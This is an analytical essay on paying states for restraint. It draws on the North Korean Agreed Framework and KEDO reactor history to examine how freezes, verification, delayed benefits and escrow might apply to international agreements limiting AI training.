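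In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should remain in control of major military decisions involving AI. The agreement limits how the two countries use AI, but not what AI they train. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work, and that Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

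## What kind of restraint a payment buys

The Shenzhen agreement on military AI commits two governments to a policy but does not close any data centres. A state that accepts payment for restraint can offer a firmer commitment. It can sign a treaty, which creates a legal duty. It can freeze a programme, which stops the work but leaves the plant standing, or dismantle the plant, so that restarting would take years. A payer would most like the recipient to lose interest in the weapon, because monitoring would then be unnecessary, but no contract can guarantee that.

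The Soviet Union got North Korea to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and the United States got it to freeze its graphite reactors in 1994. Neither got the reactors dismantled, although neglect during the freeze ruined two of the three. Whether North Korea's intentions ever changed is still disputed.

### The signature of 1985

Hecker (2010) points out in *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises* that North Korea had no legal duty to declare the plants it was building for itself at Yongbyon before it joined the NPT. Hecker is a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and visited North Korea repeatedly from 2004. Joining the treaty created the duty but changed little in practice for more than six years. In June 1990 a British minister told Parliament that North Korea was the only NPT member with significant nuclear facilities and no safeguards agreement (Hansard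 1990). Hecker believes North Korea delayed an agreement because it wanted to hide its construction work, though its official complaint about American weapons in the South may also have been sincere.

Prompt compliance would also have restrained North Korea less than one might expect. The NPT allows members to separate plutonium if inspectors can account for it. North Korea could have declared everything in 1987, built up a legal stock of plutonium under IAEA seals, and left the treaty on three months' notice.

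The signature later had some value because it gave the IAEA the right to ask for samples, records and access. It was also the basis for the agency's April 1993 finding that North Korea had broken its obligations. Hecker thinks the North Koreans underestimated both the inspectors' laboratory methods and the strictness of the treaty. Such a signature makes a violation easier to expose and condemn, but it doesn't remove the means of committing one.

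### What the freeze achieved

The freeze that the United States obtained from North Korea in 1994 went beyond what the NPT requires, and the UN Security Council called it voluntary, according to the IAEA. In Fischer's reading, Washington decided that it could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not any further separation, even under inspection.

The small reactor that North Korea shut down could produce about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year under ideal conditions, roughly enough for one bomb, according to *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016). Most of the freeze's value lay in the two larger reactors, which were still under construction. *Can the North Korean nuclear crisis be resolved?* (Hecker, 2015) puts their combined output at about 300 kilograms a year. At 6 kilograms per bomb, that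 would be enough for fifty bombs. In *Normalization by Other Means* (2020), Lawrence, who also worked on the 2016 study, gives a more cautious estimate of around thirty bombs' worth a year from the completed complex.

Lawrence estimates that by the time the Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea had effectively given up more than 98 per cent of its emerging plutonium complex, and credits the figure to the work with Hecker. Hecker's output figures give the same proportion:

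300 / (300 + 6) ≈ 98 per cent.

The 98 per cent refers to future annual capacity, not to plutonium that North Korea handed over. It assumes that both large reactors would have been finished and run well, which is open to doubt. Ri Hong Sop, the director at Yongbyon, told American visitors that the 50 MWe reactor had been within a year of completion in 1994, but its two cooling towers were no more than part of a foundation. North Korea's economy was also collapsing at the time.

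Even on a more pessimistic view of those projects, the freeze achieved a good deal. The small reactor alone could have produced up to 48 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about eight bombs, in the eight years it sat idle. In 2010 Hecker judged that an unchecked programme could have produced a hundred or more weapons by then, whereas North Korea actually had enough plutonium for four to eight.

The freeze also left North Korea with plutonium and an intact reprocessing plant. North Korea may have separated between 2 and 10 kilograms of plutonium before 1994, but nobody established the true figure. The spent fuel stored at Yongbyon, near the plant, held another 20 to 30 kilograms. The IAEA held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea about verifying its original inventory but made no progress on the main issues. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that verification would take three to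 four years, and North Korea would not discuss a programme of work.

### How quickly North Korea could undo it

North Korean engineers maintained the small reactor throughout the freeze. They also kept fuel rods made before 1994 wrapped in plastic, and most were still usable. When the bargain collapsed, they surprised many foreign analysts by restarting the reactor in early 2003. They reprocessed the stored spent fuel the same year. That part of the freeze delayed the programme by eight years without making it much harder to resume.

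The two larger reactors, by contrast, deteriorated because nobody maintained them. In 2005 Ri still hoped to complete the 50 MWe unit on its original site. A year later he said that steel had rusted, that the supplier factories had to recover first, and that importing anything was difficult. The American visitors concluded in 2007 that neither large reactor was worth salvaging, and in 2010 they saw workers tearing down the 50 MWe one. North Korea had dismantled nothing under the Agreed Framework, but the buildings and the industry that supplied them had decayed during the halt. Lawrence saw this decay as part of how the bargain worked, since each further year of the freeze made returning to the old programme more expensive.

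A later episode shows that demolition can achieve less than neglect. In June 2008, under a new agreement, North Korea blew up the small reactor's cooling tower, allegedly in return for 2.5 million dollars from Washington. The demolition was easy to film, but the tower was fairly easy to replace. North Korea restarted the reactor in 2013, apparently cooling it with river water drawn through a pump house built for a new reactor next door. Braun and colleagues suspect that the lack of cooling explains some of the delay in restarting it.

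Lawrence finds that North Korea's nuclear activity during the eight years rose and fell with the fortunes of the KEDO reactor project, and infers that its leaders were responding to signs of American commitment. After visiting in February 2008, during a later negotiation, Hecker believed that the leadership had decided to end plutonium production for good if the other governments kept their promises, while retaining the means to restart. Both accounts describe a conditional willingness to stop, which is weaker than a lasting change of mind. By 2010 Hecker thought that no price would be high enough to buy the weapons North Korea had.

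### The uranium route

A bomb can also use highly enriched uranium, which can be made without a reactor. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the uranium-235. A centrifuge plant fits into an ordinary industrial building, so satellites can easily miss it.

The 1994 Agreed Framework froze North Korea's "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities", none of which needed enriched uranium. *Diplomacy and North Korea* (Thalheimer, 2017) therefore places enrichment outside the agreement. But another clause, in the text circulated by the IAEA, committed North Korea to "consistently take steps to implement" its 1992 declaration with South Korea. Clause 3 of that declaration bars both Koreas from possessing reprocessing or enrichment facilities (reproduced in Nautilus Institute, *ROK-DPRK Joint Declaration of the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula*, 1992). American officials therefore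 accused North Korea of violating both the letter and the spirit of the Agreed Framework.

Thalheimer is right about the freeze, and the officials were right that the wider agreement did not leave North Korea free to enrich. It is harder to say whether North Korea had broken the letter of the agreement by 2002, because "take steps to implement" is a loose obligation and buying centrifuge parts is not the same as possessing an enrichment plant. The practical gap was in inspection, because the inspectors at Yongbyon were assigned to watch five named facilities and the agreement did not require full safeguards elsewhere until the light-water reactor project was well advanced.

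Evidence of a secret programme had been building up since the late 1990s. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, later wrote that North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan, the head of a Pakistani enrichment laboratory. Hecker also cites North Korea's purchase from Russia of aluminium tubes suitable for centrifuges, and its attempt to buy more from Germany. Braun and colleagues discuss research indicating that North Korean specialists trained at Khan's laboratory.

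None of this showed how far the programme had got. American intelligence estimated in November 2002 that a plant was at least three years from operation and might eventually make enough material for two or more weapons a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) says there was no confidence at the time about the programme's size.

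North Korea denied having an enrichment programme until 2009. In November 2010 it showed Hecker and his colleagues a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges, installed in less than two years. It said the centrifuges were making reactor fuel, but Braun and colleagues calculate that they could produce 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if reconfigured. They conclude that building the plant so fast required earlier work, probably more than a decade of it, and that the American accusation of 2002 was correct. Hecker had written earlier in 2010 that North Korea had never developed enrichment on an industrial scale. The 2010 plant confirms that a programme existed in 2002 but gives little indication of its size then, since North Korea may have made many of the centrifuges in 2008 or later.

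### Planned cheating or a hedge

On one reading, North Korea never meant to give up the bomb and traded away its plutonium plants to gain time for a secret uranium programme. An account published by the Center for American Progress calls that programme "utterly incompatible" with the Agreed Framework. Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, two of the American officials Lawrence interviewed, blamed the agreement's collapse entirely on North Korean cheating, while others gave a more mixed account.

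Lawrence thinks the theory that North Korea planned to cheat from the start makes little sense. When North Korea proposed the trade in 1993, its plutonium programme was well advanced, while its enrichment work consisted of modest studies. On that theory, it was giving up a nearly certain route to the bomb for a distant one, and asking for reactors it could not fuel without foreign help. The available intelligence suggests that enrichment lay dormant until 1997, when the reactor project was already in difficulty. He concludes that North Korea pursued enrichment as insurance against the bargain's collapse.

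A reasonable answer to his puzzle is that a government that feared losing its plutonium plants anyway might well sell them and look for a route that was easier to hide. The plants were visible to satellites, and in 1994 American officers were planning strikes on the small reactor. The 1997 date also depends on intelligence about a programme that foreign analysts repeatedly misjudged, and Braun and colleagues suspect that some centrifuge work began in the 1970s or 1980s.

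The known sequence fits hedging better than planned cheating, but that does not excuse North Korea. Hecker, who also describes the programme as a hedge, says it violated both the Agreed Framework and the country's NPT commitments. The difference between the two readings matters most when a payer discovers a secret programme and has to decide how to respond. Faster delivery may persuade a hedging recipient to stop, but one that always meant to cheat will take the delivery and carry on. In either case, the agreement needs to cover every practical route to the forbidden capability and give inspectors the right to look beyond the declared sites.

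### What a state could freeze in AI

A freeze requires something that inspectors can find and count. In AI that means large training runs, stocks of specialised chips, and the data centres that house them. Scher and colleagues think such limits can be verified because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Under their draft treaty, governments would locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. At first they would need regular physical access, but later tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the checking.

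Small clusters would escape this system, and a rough calculation shows how much they could do. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. In a year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, 16 of them could perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations.

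A cluster too small for routine inspection could train a model with about 2 × 10²³ operations. That is a fifth of the amount at which the draft bans training and twenty times the amount above which it requires approval, so a state could break the approval rule on such a cluster. If training methods improved threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the same cluster could, after three years, produce a model that would have needed about 5 × 10²⁴ operations at the start, roughly what it took to train DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

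This is why the draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which is the hardest part of the programme to freeze. Some of it needs large experiments, but some needs only a few people and modest computers, and the result may be a page of code. Scher and colleagues would rely on legal bans, interviews and whistleblowers. A payer could reasonably expect those methods to expose a large institute, but not a small group working in secret.

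### Routes that bypass the frozen data centres

A state could also download a capable model instead of training one on its own territory. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are public, and anyone who already has a copy can keep it. Training either model would exceed the draft's limit, but gpt-oss-120B runs on a single H100. A promise not to train above that limit therefore does not stop a state from using such models or adapting them with relatively little further training.

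Another method is distillation, in which a developer copies a stronger model's behaviour by sending it many questions and training a weaker model on the answers. This usually takes much less computing power than training a model of similar ability from scratch. The company that runs the stronger model can limit bulk use and close suspicious accounts, but customers can spread their questions over many accounts or go through intermediaries. An inspector in the recipient's data centres might see only a modest training run within the permitted limits.

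Renting foreign compute would get round a purely domestic freeze more completely. Engineers can start a training run from another continent and download the finished weights. North Korea could not have rented a reactor like this, because it would still have had to bring the plutonium home. To close this route, a payer would need the countries that host data centres to identify who uses them and report large training runs. Even a sincere promise from the recipient could not achieve that alone.

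How much these gaps matter depends on what the payer wants. If it wants to keep a state from overtaking the leaders, rented compute is a greater concern than downloading or distillation, because it could support a full frontier programme, while a copy usually trails the original. If it wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, a copy that arrives a year late may be just as harmful. A freeze on large training runs would then restrict the wrong activity, much as a freeze on graphite reactors did nothing about centrifuges.

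### Whether inspectors could check the limits

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the most detailed comparison of nuclear and AI inspection, reviews inspection under non-proliferation treaties, American-Russian arms agreements and nuclear test bans. The strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failure, but earlier and weaker systems did fail. The IAEA's older safeguards focused on the facilities that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections.

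North Korea fits this pattern closely. Inspectors detected its false declaration in 1992 and reliably monitored the declared plants during the freeze, but the centrifuges were elsewhere, and evidence of them came from intelligence agencies and the country's purchases abroad.

Baker is cautiously optimistic about inspecting AI. States have accepted intrusive measures before: nearly all have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres need not cost more than inspecting nuclear plants. But first, engineers would need to develop secure ways of checking chips without exposing a company's data, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. Baker considers only training on large numbers of specialised chips,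 so the argument does not extend to downloaded models, distillation or research by small groups.

Two years later, Scher and colleagues proposed a much stricter regime. They believed it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it then, but warned that new development methods and the spread of hardware could weaken it. Britain's AI Security Institute and other bodies can test what a model does, but testing does not reveal a model that a government has hidden.

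Verifying a paid agreement with a middle power might be easier than verifying a worldwide halt. The supplier would know how many advanced chips it had sold to that country, and could make further sales depend on inspectors finding all of them. That would give a fairly good account of the declared stock. Detecting smuggled chips and work done abroad would still require intelligence gathering, as detecting North Korea's centrifuges did.

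### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Baker points to similarities between the two fields, including the need to restrict companies as well as governments, to protect secrets, and to track equipment with both civilian and dangerous uses across a whole country. However, states may be less willing to accept costly inspections for AI, because they have tended to give its security risks lower priority. They would also give up more under a freeze. North Korea gave up reactors that produced very little electricity, whereas the chips used for frontier training can also serve hospitals, banks and research laboratories.

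Time also affects the two technologies differently. A half-built reactor rusts, and by 2002 North Korea's plutonium programme was in worse shape than in 1994. AI chips lose value even faster, but a state can replace them with better ones if someone will sell them, and model weights do not wear out. Researchers elsewhere also keep publishing methods and releasing models, so a country that stopped for eight years could resume from a more advanced position than where it stopped.

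Know-how survives a nuclear freeze too. Braun and colleagues thought in 2016 that North Korea could still build a new 50 MWe reactor, and Hecker considers the evidence overwhelming that it built the reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. But turning that knowledge into plutonium takes a large plant and years of construction, whereas someone with a finished AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

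For the same reason, dismantlement has no full equivalent in AI. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a reactor and can count surrendered chips, but they cannot confirm that a government has deleted its last copy of a file. A payer could buy the removal of hardware and a monitored halt to large training runs. It would probably have to keep paying to maintain the halt because, unlike North Korea's large reactors, an AI programme does not become harder to restart with each idle year.

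## Benefits that arrive years after the concession

A payer that has to keep paying for a halt must decide how much to hand over early. In 1994 the United States held back most of what North Korea had asked for. North Korea stopped its reactors within weeks of signing, but the replacement reactors were due nine years later.

### Why neither side wanted to go first

Lawrence calls the difficulty between the two governments a commitment problem, a term he takes from the political scientist James Fearon. Two sides have a commitment problem when both would prefer some bargain to their present position but cannot reach it, because at least one of them would later have reason to break it. They may agree completely on the terms, but both can foresee how their incentives will change once one side has done its part.

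North Korea's plutonium programme was the main reason the United States was talking to North Korea, so it was the country's only real bargaining chip. If North Korea had dismantled everything in 1995 in return for a written promise of reactors, trade and embassies, the United States would have had what it wanted and less reason to deliver reactors that were expensive and unpopular in Congress. A larger promise would not have solved this, and might have made it worse, because the United States would have saved more by breaking it.

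The Americans, in turn, worried that if the promised reactors came first, North Korea could keep its graphite reactors as well, and Washington would be back to sanctions and military threats. Each delegation therefore tried to get the other's concessions early. According to Lawrence, the North Koreans spoke of keeping "leverage until the bitter end" and complained that American demands would leave their country naked.

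One way around the problem is to divide the exchange into steps, so that neither side ever gives much more than it has received. In July 1993 North Korea offered to dismantle its plutonium complex in phases, and the final arrangement followed that approach.

### The paired steps of 1995

Annex 3 of the supply agreement that KEDO and North Korea signed in New York on 15 December 1995 sets out the detailed order of events. The White House fact sheet *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995) says KEDO would aim to deliver the reactors in 2003 and that this schedule and North Korea's steps were "mutually conditional". The pairs below follow the fact sheet and Lawrence's reconstruction of the annex.

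| North Korea's step | Matching step by KEDO or the United States |
|---|---|
| Freeze the graphite reactors and reprocessing | Clinton's letter of assurance; first oil shipments |
| Let the IAEA resume ordinary inspections outside the frozen plants | Creation of KEDO and signing of the supply agreement |
| Comply fully with safeguards, including inspection of a suspected waste site | Completion of a "significant portion" of the first reactor, without key nuclear components |
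| Begin sending the 8,000 spent fuel rods abroad | Begin delivering key nuclear components for the first reactor |
| Finish sending the rods abroad | Finish delivering those components |
| Begin dismantling the frozen plants | Complete the first reactor |
| Finish dismantling them | Complete the second reactor |

*Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001) places the end of the fuel transfer slightly later, when the first reactor was complete. On either account, North Korea would have given up its spent fuel before it received any electricity, and KEDO would have finished one reactor before North Korea had to dismantle anything.

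The two sides completed only the first two pairs.

### How much of a reactor KEDO could build before inspections

The third pair had nearly prevented an agreement. North Korea wanted to see substantial construction before it let inspectors look for the missing plutonium, because the uncertainty was part of its leverage. American law barred exporting a reactor's nuclear components to a country that was not in good standing with the IAEA. So the American delegation asked experts in Washington how much of a light-water reactor a builder could complete without those components. Lawrence reports that the resulting compromise became known as the "percent solution".

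Under this compromise, KEDO could prepare the site, pour foundations and put up buildings while the inspectors waited, and manufacturers could work on the first reactor's equipment in South Korea. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, lists the pressure vessel, the coolant pumps and the control rod system among the parts that American export law treats as major components. These major components would stay out of North Korea until the IAEA was satisfied. Both sides would then have good reason to take the next step, because KEDO would have spent a great deal on a plant that was useless without them, and North Korea would have a nearly finished power station that it could not run.

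However, the compromise put a long inspection in the middle of the construction schedule. The IAEA needed three to four years to check North Korea's plutonium accounts, and North Korea did not have to let it begin until KEDO had built a significant portion of the first reactor. According to *KEDO Pours Concrete for North Korean Nuclear Reactor* (Kerr, 2002), North Korea reportedly told the United States, South Korea and Japan in August 2002 that it would allow no such inspections for at least three more years. The inspectors would then have started in 2005 at the earliest and finished in 2008 or 2009. The key components could not have arrived until they finished, so the reactor could not have met even its revised completion date of 2008.

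American officials saw the danger and urged North Korea to admit the inspectors early. The IAEA's director general had been asking for this for years. The schedule did not oblige North Korea to agree. Waiting also made the inspectors' job harder because, as May and colleagues note, evidence about past plutonium production becomes less useful with time.

### The 2003 target and the actual work

KEDO did not sign a preliminary contract with South Korea's state-controlled power company until August 1997. The main contract, with a base price of $4.182 billion, followed on 15 December 1999. By then, more than half the time between the Agreed Framework and the 2003 target had passed. The Arms Control Association attributes part of that delay to complicated legal and financial provisions. The contract took effect in February 2000, after KEDO concluded loan agreements with South Korean and Japanese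 state banks.

The early work prepared the site but produced no electricity. KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project* describes housing, roads, a breakwater, a training centre and the removal of 5.4 million cubic metres of rock and soil, including the levelling of a 60-metre mountain. Excavation for the reactor buildings began in September 2001, and the foundations followed in August 2002. A week after the foundation ceremony, a North Korean spokesman complained that the Americans had only just started tamping the ground for a plant they had promised for 2003.

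In 2003, the target year, workers were still installing the steel lining of the first containment building, and KEDO had postponed work on the second reactor. The project was 34.5 per cent complete when KEDO ended it in May 2006, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*.

Even a finished reactor would not have supplied electricity right away. GAO reported that North Korea's grid could not carry the output of two reactors that large. An upgrade might cost $750 million, and nobody was legally obliged to pay for it.

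### What a delayed promise is worth

The cost of waiting is easier to see with a formula. Let *b*ₜ be the benefit due in year *t*. Let *d* be the yearly discount factor, so that a government with *d* = 0.9 values 100 next year as much as 90 now. Let *s* be the chance that the promise survives any one year. The promise is then worth

*V* = Σₜ *d*ᵗ × *s*ᵗ × *b*ₜ.

The earlier inequality used a single chance of delivery, *q*. Here that chance shrinks with every year of waiting. With *d* and *s* both at 0.9, a benefit of 100 due in year nine is worth

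100 × 0.9⁹ × 0.9⁹ ≈ 15

at signing. If the payer instead delivers the same 100 in nine equal yearly instalments, starting after one year, the promise is worth about 40. The payer spends the same nominal amount, but the recipient values the instalments at more than twice as much.

These values are illustrative. Nobody knows how heavily Kim Jong Il discounted the future, although a government facing famine probably cared more than most about the next year. The chance of default also varies from year to year, since a change of government in the paying country can raise it sharply.

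The reactors were also only partly a gift, because North Korea was to repay the cost of each one, without interest, over the 20 years after its completion, with no payments in the first three. At *d* = 0.9, those repayments would be worth about a third of the price when a reactor was finished. The net benefit was therefore about two thirds of the price, so on the assumptions above, a promise of reactors costing 100 would have been worth about 10 at signing.

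### Why the payer still wants to wait

Instalments are much more attractive to the recipient, but once the payer has paid one, it no longer gives the recipient a reason to comply. The next table shows the value of what remains to be paid, using the same assumptions and supposing that the payer has kept to its schedule.

| Years since signing | Single payment of 100 in year nine | Remaining yearly instalments |
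|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 40 |
| 3 | 28 | 34 |
| 6 | 53 | 22 |
| 8 | 81 | 9 |

A single late payment gives the recipient little reason to join the agreement but a strong reason to stay in it once the payment date is close. Instalments give it a strong reason to join but little reason to stay when few payments remain. After the last instalment, the recipient has no more payments to lose by leaving, which is a problem for a payer that wants permanent restraint.

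American policy in 1994 reflected this concern. *Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool* (Martin 1999) describes benefits released at a series of "checkpoints" over several years. The aim was to lengthen what the political scientist Robert Axelrod called the shadow of the future, the influence of expected later dealings on present behaviour. The State Department also told GAO that it had deliberately kept the Agreed Framework non-binding so that the United States could adjust to North Korea's conduct. The supply agreement was binding on KEDO but not on the United States.

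Holding back the nuclear components protected the payer. KEDO was able to stop the project, after its members had put nearly 2 billion dollars into the first reactor by Lawrence's figure. Some critics had expected the leverage to disappear. Victor Gilinsky, a former American nuclear regulator whom Martin quotes, predicted in 1994 that if North Korea broke its word, the United States would be unable to stop the project and would become the hostage.

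It worked less well as an incentive, because a late payment becomes more valuable over time only if its date stays fixed. If the project had been on schedule in October 2002, eight years after signing, North Korea would have been about a year from its first reactor, a prospect worth 81 on the table's assumptions. With completion no earlier than 2008, it was worth at most 28. This does not prove that the delays caused the collapse, since North Korea had begun buying enrichment equipment well before October 2002, but the payment that should have given it the strongest reason to comply was still years away.

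The oil was better matched to what North Korea gave up for it than the reactors were. North Korea received oil each year in return for another year without plutonium production. Dismantling its nuclear facilities was a single large concession that depended on the delivery of the reactors, and North Korea never received the reactors or dismantled the facilities.

### AI benefits that age during the wait

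A reactor finished in 2008 would have produced as much electricity as one finished in 2003. Many AI benefits would not keep their value in this way. Progress can be measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this length doubles every 3.6 months. It then grows by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

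each year. If a payer promised to hand over today's best public model in two years, the best models would by then complete tasks about a hundred times as long.

This does not make the old model a hundredth as useful. A health ministry that wanted it to translate patient records could still use it for that. But by then the ministry could probably have got a translation model elsewhere, perhaps by downloading a free one. A government that accepted the offer to avoid falling behind would lose much more.

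If a state is promised 10,000 chips of a named type, those chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as newer designs arrive. But better training methods let the same chips produce more capable models each year. A fixed stock can therefore become more useful to its owner even as the owner falls further behind the leaders. Which effect matters more depends on what the recipient wanted the chips for.

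The formula can account for obsolescence with a third yearly factor, *r*, the share of its value that a benefit keeps each year. With *d* and *s* at 0.9, a benefit of 100 due in three years is worth about 53 today if it keeps all its value, but only about 7 if it loses half its value each year (*r* = 0.5). The halving is an assumption, but the result suggests that a promise to deliver a fixed model on a schedule like KEDO's would be nearly worthless.

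AI benefits can arrive quickly. A light-water reactor takes years to build even when everyone cooperates, whereas a payer can give a foreign government access to a model on the day they sign the agreement. Data centres and power stations still take time to build, but the two sides could avoid much of the delay in an AI bargain. They could each take small steps every month and learn quickly whether the other was keeping its word.

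### Instalments, escrow and benefits that follow the frontier

The Korean case suggests that a bargain paid in instalments can survive some late deliveries. The last oil cargo for 1996–97 was due by 21 October 1997 but arrived in early December. The Arms Control Association blamed both KEDO's shortage of money and North Korea's poor facilities for unloading and storing the oil. In public, North Korea only reminded KEDO sternly of its obligations. A delay of a few weeks in one of many shipments does the recipient little harm, but the same shortage of money in a reactor project can postpone the whole benefit.

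For AI, the closest equivalent is a monthly allowance of cloud computing or model access. This suits a halt in training, which the recipient also maintains month by month, and the payer can suspend the allowance if inspectors find a violation. Chip shipments suit the payer less well because the recipient accumulates the chips. The main weakness for the recipient is that the payer can stop at any instalment. Even the small American contribution to KEDO depended on yearly appropriations, and in December 1995 the administration's request for $22 million was still pending in Congress, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Dan Poneman* (1995). Small monthly instalments are also a poor exchange for a large, irreversible step by the recipient, such as surrendering its chips.

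Escrow would deal with that last difficulty. The payer deposits the benefit with a third party, which releases it when the recipient has done its part. This raises *s*, because a later government in the paying country cannot simply withhold it. Escrow does not shorten the wait, however, and chips or model weights would become outdated in the meantime. Money holds its value better, but it helps little if the payer later refuses export licences for the chips the recipient meant to buy.

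KEDO's arrangement resembled escrow, but no independent third party held the goods. Manufacturers had made some of the reactor equipment, which stayed in storage in South Korea, the United States, Japan and France. When the project ended, KEDO gave the equipment to the South Korean power company, and North Korea had no enforceable claim to it. A real escrow agent would need to hold the goods or money somewhere beyond the payer's control.

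The agent would also need a rule for deciding when the recipient had complied, and the evidence may be unclear. May and colleagues imagine inspectors calculating from the waste at Yongbyon that North Korea separated 8 kilograms of plutonium, when North Korea declares and presents only 6. The difference might remain unexplained even if North Korea cooperated fully. They suggest that a discrepancy of about 25 per cent could be acceptable in that case, but expect the final judgement to be political. An escrow agent for an AI agreement would face the same problem if a country's chip count fell 5 per cent short of its suppliers' records. The contract could set a tolerance in advance, but a recipient that knew the tolerance could hide that many chips.

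A third remedy is to define the benefit relative to the current frontier. The payer promises access to a model no more than six months behind its best, rather than to a named model, or promises a fixed percentage of each year's new chips, so the benefit keeps its relative value. Justen's category of models one to three generations old already works roughly this way.

The payer cannot know what it is promising. Three years from now, at the rate assumed above, a model six months behind the frontier would complete tasks about a thousand times as long as one six months behind it today. It might also help its users design weapons or attack computer networks. The payer would want an exception for dangerous capabilities, but a broad exception would let it withhold almost anything and would lower the recipient's estimate of *s*. The two sides could also disagree about where the frontier was, since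 a company can keep its strongest model to itself and sell a weaker one.

For a continuing halt, a payer could limit this risk by offering supervised use of recent models, without handing over their weights, and renewing the offer every few months. For the surrender of chips or the closure of a data centre, money in escrow would work better, with a share released after each verified step. If North Korea had been paid partly this way, it could have begun dismantling without waiting for a finished reactor, although it would still have had to trust the inspectors and whoever held the money.

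## Benefits the recipient cannot use alone, or can misuse

A payer can safely offer the use of a model that it hosts, because it can switch the service off. This worries the recipient, because once its hospitals and tax offices run on the service, the payer could threaten to cut it off in disputes unrelated to the agreement. If the payer instead hands over something durable, such as a large stock of chips, the recipient no longer needs to trust the payer, but it could use the chips for the work it has promised to stop.

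Each of the two light-water reactors offered to North Korea would have stood there for 40 years or more, and KEDO could hardly have taken it back. But North Korea could not have run either one without foreign help.

### What the reactors needed from abroad

The reactors' most obvious need was fuel. KEDO was to supply the first load. After that, North Korea would have had to buy enriched fuel or send its own uranium abroad for enrichment, which Von Hippel and Hayes (1996), in *DPRK Energy Sector*, thought more likely than building an enrichment plant. Few countries enrich uranium on an industrial scale, so the suppliers would have had considerable leverage. Hayes (1993), in *Should the United States Supply Light Water Reactors to Pyongyang?*, noted that North Korea could reduce this leverage by stockpiling fuel, if it could afford to and wasn't detected.

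Running the reactors would also have required outside knowledge. Fuel changes over its years in a reactor, and operators rely on experience from plants around the world to manage it safely. An accident could cost more than ordinary insurers would cover, so Lawrence lists membership in international insurance pools among the things a reactor owner needs from other countries.

The electricity grid was a more immediate problem. As a rule of thumb, no single generating unit should provide more than 10 to 20 per cent of a system's capacity, because the rest may fail if that unit stops unexpectedly. Von Hippel and Hayes put the North Korean grid at about 8,000 megawatts. One 1,000 MWe reactor would have been an eighth of that and the pair a quarter, which they considered marginal. But the grid often ran as several separate, much smaller pieces. An older American table that Hayes reprinted was stricter,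 with a minimum of 20,000 megawatts of installed capacity to support one plant of that size.

The electricity supply was also unsteady. Its frequency was supposed to be 60 hertz, but it often fell to between 57 and 59 and sometimes to 54. Swings like these can force a reactor to shut down. Controllers coordinated 62 power stations by telephone and telex. Floods in 1995 and 1996 reportedly disabled as much as 85 per cent of North Korea's hydroelectric capacity, and by 1996 the country was generating about half as much electricity as in 1990.

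North Korea could not use all the fuel oil as it arrived. Von Hippel and Hayes estimate that in 1996 it put more than 150,000 tonnes into storage, equal to nearly a third of KEDO's deliveries that year. Stored oil also weakens the payer's leverage, since a recipient with full tanks can go longer without the next shipment.

### Cheaper ways to supply the same energy

Hayes thought a nuclear plant should be North Korea's lowest energy priority. The government itself estimated that industry typically wasted 30 to 50 per cent of the energy it received. Insulating buildings, repairing boilers and reducing power line losses would have provided more useful energy for less money. A reactor would cost more than 3 billion dollars and probably take eight to ten years. Three years later, Von Hippel and Hayes judged that efficiency and renewable energy could replace the KEDO reactors at lower cost and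 on at least a similar timescale, but that these measures were "not politically substitutable" for the reactors.

Another alternative was conventional power stations, which KEDO could have built faster and matched to the size of the grid. Fuel would have been a problem, because North Korea's coal-fired stations were already short of coal. Even so, in January 1995 Gary Milhollin, a non-proliferation specialist, told a Senate committee that the Clinton administration accepted that coal plants would be much faster and cheaper. He said that nobody outside North Korea seemed to know why it wanted light-water reactors. Supporters of the agreement could reply only that North Korea would not have accepted anything else.

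### Lawrence's case that dependence was the purpose

Lawrence answers Milhollin's question by arguing that a reward North Korea could consume quickly would not have solved the commitment problem between it and the United States. North Korea needed a reward that would still give the United States a reason to cooperate after the plutonium plants were gone.

According to Lawrence, the features that made a reactor a poor reward also made it useful for showing commitment. Construction accounts for about 70 per cent of the cost of nuclear power, and the builders recover the money only if the plant runs well for decades. Lawrence uses two ideas from Fearon to explain why this matters. A sunk cost is money that a state has spent and cannot recover, which shows that it was serious. A state ties its hands when it gives itself more to lose by backing out later. The money spent on a half-built reactor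 is a sunk cost, and once the reactor is running it ties the hands of both sides, because its owner needs fuel and advice while its builder wants repayment and no accidents. A coal plant shows less commitment in both ways, since it is cheaper to build and its owner can buy fuel from almost anyone.

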